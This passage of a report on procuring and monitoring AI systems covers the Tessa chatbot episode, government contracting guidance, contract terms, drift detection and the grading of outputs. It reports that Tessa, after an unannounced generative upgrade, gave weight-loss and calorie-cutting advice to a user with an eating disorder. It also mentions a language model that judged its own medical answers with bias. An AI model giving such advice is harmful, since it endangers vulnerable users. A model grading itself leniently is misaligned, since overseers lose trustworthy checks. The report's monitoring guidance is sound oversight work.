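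After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more among the women who used the chatbot, Tessa, than among those who waited, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The Tessa users' odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). The trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or acceptance of thinness as an ideal. Because it compared Tessa with waiting, it does not show whether a leaflet or a support group would have done as well.

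The chatbot Tessa became a free resource of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) in February 2022, according to the Houston Herald. That year the company that ran it, now called Cass, upgraded its systems and added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in May 2023, as NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa, a consultant named Sharon Maxwell asked the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, received advice on losing weight and cutting calories. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after she sent screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA said the chatbot may have given harmful information.

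NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA knew of the upgrade. Cass's founder told Michigan Public that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive said Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would have refused it. The founder also said NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer earlier in 2023, but the chief executive did not know which incident he meant.

NEDA was warned at least once, in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder charity complained that Tessa was telling users to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass removed the text and said it came from the script, but the researchers deny writing it.

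Some researchers doubt that Tessa was ever fully scripted. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* points out that it already included a "proprietary AI algorithm" and cites a user who wrote about self-hatred and having no friends and got a cheerful reply about recognizing "great qualities". Software that picks from a fixed list of replies can pick a bad one, but it can't invent a diet plan. Rule-based designs also remain workable. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, a 2026 evaluation of another rule-based chatbot, found high user satisfaction in its first six months of public use.

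A later commentary, *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, takes the episode as a sign that AI can go wrong even after a randomized trial. A simpler reading is that the trial tested one product and the public used another with the same name. NEDA could have caught the difference with a short program, because the original Tessa had a finite list of messages. The program could have checked every message Tessa sent against the approved list and raised an alarm at the first one not on it.

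### What the guidance requires

Governments publish plenty of advice on buying AI, but much of it is optional, including some of the terms that would have helped NEDA most.

The UK's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise central government departments to test a system throughout its life, keep logs that allow an audit, and agree in advance what happens when the contract ends. *PPN 017* (2025), a British procurement policy note, includes a sample question that asks bidders whether their product or service uses AI. Asking it is optional, and departments should not score the answer. A supplier could truthfully answer "no" and add a generative feature a year later, so the buyer should write the answer into the contract and require the supplier to get consent before doing anything that would change it.

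In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it for changes and plan how to reassess it after a significant modification. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

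An agency can avoid these duties by not labelling a system high-impact. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm counted more than 50 uses of generative or similar AI in civilian agencies' purchasing and administration in 2026, only one of them labelled high-impact. Timm represents contractors and wants agencies to face the same scrutiny as his clients, but the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found the same fault in June 2026. The department had not labelled its chat tool because managers thought of it as a kind of search engine.

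OMB's companion memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets the rules for purchases. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and any independent evaluation must use the agency's own data, which the supplier should not be able to see. Contracts must also protect the agency from becoming dependent on one supplier, and bar the supplier from training commercial models on non-public data without consent. However, the memorandum only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. It asks them only to consider requiring notice of new features, so an agency could comply with M-25-22 and still not be told by its supplier about a generative upgrade.

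A third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers large language models. Agencies must ask the supplier for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The memorandum is meant to keep ideological bias out of government models, but these documents also help a buyer write down the intended use. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A buyer can address the first criticism by using the supplier's documents to decide which tests to run, but never in place of those tests.

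The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, offers a guide and a contract clause. The *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide* is non-binding and describes its contents as prompts for thought. The clause, in force since 19 October 2026, binds contractors whose contracts include it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service and requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours.

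The European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Public buyers don't have to use them, but a supplier that signs a contract containing them must comply. The March 2025 version for high-risk systems covers risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight. Matters such as payment, acceptance and liability belong in the rest of the contract. The EU has postponed the corresponding duties in the AI Act, but a buyer can use the clauses to impose similar duties by contract before the Act's take effect.

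The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises public buyers to include procedures in the contract for handling incidents and restoring old versions. It also warns that "accuracy" can hide a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

### Writing the contract

The table turns this guidance into terms that a hospital, bank or council could use.

| Term | What the contract should provide | Required by | Suggested by |
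|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Permitted users, inputs, outputs and decisions, with no new kind of output without written consent | M-26-04 (agencies must request the supplier's use policy) | *PPN 017* (ask whether the service uses AI) |
| Acceptance test | Pass marks on the buyer's own cases, which the supplier has not seen | M-25-22 (test offers as far as practicable) | Open Contracting Partnership |
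| Model changes | Notice, access to the new version, and use of the old one until the new one passes | M-25-21 (reassess high-impact systems after significant changes) | M-25-22 |
| Logs | Version, settings, input and output for every case, in a format the buyer can export | The EU's high-risk clauses, if the contract includes them | *Guidelines for AI procurement* |
| Incidents | A deadline for reporting harmful outputs, including those at other customers | GSA's clause (72 hours, for violations of the clause) | Open Contracting Partnership |
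| Fallback | The right to switch off at once, and help with restoring the previous version | M-25-21 (a fail-safe for high-impact systems, where practicable) | Open Contracting Partnership |
| Exit | Return of data, labels and logs in a usable format, and deletion of the supplier's copies | M-25-22 (protection against lock-in) | *Guidelines for AI procurement* |

An acceptance test needs to specify the number of cases as well as the pass percentage. Suppose a hospital will pay for a model that sorts referral letters only if it catches at least 180 of 200 urgent letters. A model with a true sensitivity of 92% would fail by chance about one time in eight, and one with 88% would pass more than one time in five. If the hospital can't accept that risk, it has to collect more urgent letters or set a higher pass mark, and agree on this with the supplier before the test so that they don't argue afterwards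 about whether the result was luck.

The term on model changes is the hardest to write well. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's clause gives contractors seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. If the seven days run from the change, an agency could use a worse model for a week before hearing about it. The clause also relies on the contractor to recognize that the change is for the worse. Cass described its upgrade as an "enhanced" feature, and a supplier in its position might see nothing to report. A safer term would require suppliers to report any change to the model, its instructions, its filters or the kinds of output it can produce, even if they consider it an improvement.

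According to Will, the government also has the right to run its own assessments and to suspend use of the model at any time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice of a change, access to the successor model, and tests run by the buyer. Few private buyers have GSA's bargaining power, and NEDA, which paid Cass nothing, probably had almost none. A buyer that can't get these terms can still refuse to use the product where an unannounced change could hurt someone.

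A reasonable clause for the referral letters would require the supplier to run the old and new versions side by side for 90 days. The hospital would repeat its acceptance test in the first 30 days, leaving 60 to fix any problem or find another supplier.

### How updates reach the buyer

A locked narrow model does not learn or change while in use. The supplier delivers a file, and the hospital runs it until it chooses to install another. Before switching, the hospital can run both versions on the same letters and read every letter on which they disagree. The lock also has to cover everything around the model, including the threshold and the software that prepares the inputs, because changing the threshold also changes the results. The disadvantage is that a locked model does not adapt when patients, equipment and forms change.

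A manufacturer can get FDA approval in advance for a plan to change a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells a narrow model that finds diabetic eye disease and expects to retrain it for new cameras. Its plan could specify how many images it will collect from each camera and what sensitivity and specificity the retrained model must reach. The company can release the retrained model without a new FDA review only if it meets those requirements. The company could not use the plan to widen the device's intended use.

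These plans let manufacturers correct drift without waiting for a regulator. But a hospital can receive an updated model that the FDA has never examined, and the manufacturer's test may not include patients like the hospital's own. A hospital should therefore ask for the change plan before it buys and test each update on its own cases.

With a hosted general model, the supplier decides when the model changes. Some suppliers let customers request a fixed, dated version, which is much better than using a general name that always points to the latest one. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and customers must then switch whether or not they are ready. Even an unchanged name does not guarantee that the model stays the same, as Simpson and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6.

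These differences depend more on who controls the model file than on how broad the model is. A hospital that runs an open-weight general model on its own servers can keep the same version in use, whereas a narrow model hosted by its supplier can change overnight, as Tessa did.

### Detecting a fall in performance

Drift is a change over time in inputs, outcomes or the model itself that alters performance. Suppose the hospital bought the narrow model for referral letters, which caught 92% of urgent letters in its test. Some months later, consultants have confirmed 100 new urgent letters, and the model caught only 85 of them. If its true sensitivity were still 92%, the standard error would be √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 100), or 2.7 percentage points, so the fall of 7 points is about 2.6 standard errors. A result at least this bad would happen by chance about once in 75 times.

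That calculation treats the 92% as exact, but it came from a test on 200 urgent letters and is uncertain too. Allowing for the uncertainty in both samples, the fall is about 1.9 standard errors, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The quickest next step is to read the 15 missed letters. If nine of them come from one clinic that has just adopted a new template, the hospital has found its problem.

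Collecting the 100 urgent letters is the slow part. If 2% of letters are urgent, the hospital needs 5,000 letters, which takes 25 weeks at 200 a week. At 20%, it would take two and a half weeks, and at 0.2%, nearly five years.

The hospital also has to find the urgent letters the model missed. If consultants check only the letters it flagged, every confirmed urgent letter will be one the model caught, and its measured sensitivity will be 100% however many it misses. Reading a random sample of the rest doesn't help much. In the original test, the model labelled 9,326 letters "routine", of which 16 were urgent, so a sample of 500 would contain fewer than one urgent letter on average. It is better to have consultants record at each patient's first appointment whether the patient should have come sooner. This gives a label for almost every letter, but not until the appointment.

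Some checks give faster warnings because they need no new labels. For example, the hospital can count how many letters the model flags each week. The model should flag about 13 of every 200, so a week with 30 suggests that something has changed. But the hospital would be unlikely to detect the fall in sensitivity from 92% to 85% this way, because it removes only 14 of the 674 letters flagged each year.

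Rerunning 300 stored letters every week is a good way to detect a change in the model. A locked narrow model should give the same 300 labels each time, and any difference means someone has altered the system. A hosted general model may vary a little from run to run, so the hospital has to measure the normal variation first. This test can't detect a change in the patients or the forms, because the stored letters never change.

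The hospital should decide in advance what result will prompt an investigation. Suppose it investigates whenever the model catches 86 or fewer of 100 urgent letters. If the true sensitivity had fallen to 85%, this rule would detect the fall about two times in three. If nothing had changed, it would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. A lower limit would mean fewer false alarms but more missed falls. While the hospital waits for enough cases, it can reduce the harm by sending a consultant the letters from any new clinic or scanner.

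### Grading open-ended output

For a model that outputs only labels, software can do most of the monitoring by comparing each label with the eventual outcome. This also works for a general model that the hospital restricts to two labels. If a general model writes summaries of the letters, someone has to read a sample of the summaries next to the originals, because no later event shows whether a summary left out an allergy.

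Suppose the hospital grades 200 randomly chosen summaries a month. If 2% contain a serious error, graders will find about 4. If the rate rises to 5%, they will find about 10, which is about three standard errors above the usual number. At five minutes per summary, grading takes about 17 hours a month, and the hospital should include that time in the price of the system. The hospital can also add a few summaries with known errors to check that the graders are paying attention.

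Random samples often miss rare harms. If one conversation in 1,000 contained dangerous advice, a sample of 200 would miss it about four times in five. NEDA learned of Tessa's dieting advice because someone with experience of eating disorders asked it an obvious question. A buyer can pay such people to try the system every month and give all users an easy way to report a bad answer. It can also have another language model pick out suspicious texts for the graders to read. The graders should still read the random sample, since a language model may be a biased judge, as GPT-5.5 was of its own medical answers.

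### Many narrow models or one supplier

A hospital with 20 narrow models has 20 sets of labels, thresholds and updates to look after. If every model had enough cases for a quarterly check under the 86-in-100 rule, the hospital's 80 checks a year would produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed. Small organizations may not have the staff for this, and a neglected narrow model can be more dangerous than a well-monitored general one.

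Replacing the 20 models with one general model saves less work than it seems to. The hospital can use one contract, one security review and one logging system for all 20 tasks, but it still has to test each task separately. When the supplier retires that version of the model, the hospital has to redo all 20 tests at once.

Using a single model for every task also makes it more likely that many tasks will fail at once. Suppose any model has a 2% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the hospital uses 20 separate models whose faults are independent, it should expect 0.4 faulty tasks a year, nearly always one at a time. If it uses one general model, and a fault affects everything that model does, the expected number is the same, but all 20 tasks fail together about once in 50 years. That would do more harm, because staff could sort referral letters by hand for a week but could not do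 all 20 tasks by hand.

Separate models reduce this risk only if they don't share a point of failure. Twenty narrow models from one company can all fail if it goes bankrupt, and several models that read the same laboratory feed will all go wrong if the laboratory changes its units.

A supplier can become unavailable or expensive even while its model works perfectly. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes how, in early 2026, all US federal agencies received an order to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute between the company and the Department of Defense. An agency that used Claude for 20 tasks would have had to replace it in all 20. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OpenAI's discount deal for the US government moved from a flat fee to charges based on use in September 2026. Under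 such a deal, agencies pay more as they process more text, which can make a small narrow model attractive again for a large, repetitive job.

Zava recommends keeping a "warm fallback", an alternative ready to take over. For a general model, this could be a second company's model that the hospital has already tested on the same cases. The hospital may need to rewrite its instructions for the second model, since wording that works for one model can fail with another. For tasks where a day's delay could hurt someone, the hospital also needs staff who can still do the work by hand, so it has to let them practise.

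### Signs that should reopen the choice

M-25-22 advises agencies to decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using an AI system. It mentions changes in cost, needs, performance and the supplier's requirements. A more detailed list for either kind of model could look like this.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The system produces a kind of output that the intended use does not list | Switch it off until the supplier explains what changed |
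| Errors pass the limit set at purchase, overall or for one group | Read the errors, then retrain, restrict or replace the model |
| Staff almost never overrule the system, or overrule it much more than before | Plant known errors to see whether staff are still checking |
| A merger, new equipment or a new law changes the inputs or the correct answers | Repeat the acceptance test on new cases |
| Another department wants to use the output for a different decision | Treat it as a new purchase, with its own intended use and test |
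| The supplier retires the version, changes owner or raises the price | Test the successor, the fallback and at least one rival |
| The organization has collected enough verified labels to train a narrow model | Compare one with the general model now in use |
| A newer general model does better on the organization's own test set | Check its dangerous errors and misuse surface before switching |
| A change in the rules or the work makes a simple rule or no system sufficient | Retire the model and delete the scores nobody needs |

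One named person should have the authority to switch the system off the same day, without asking the supplier or waiting for a committee. The organization should keep the original test cases and the losing model's results so it can repeat the comparison in days.
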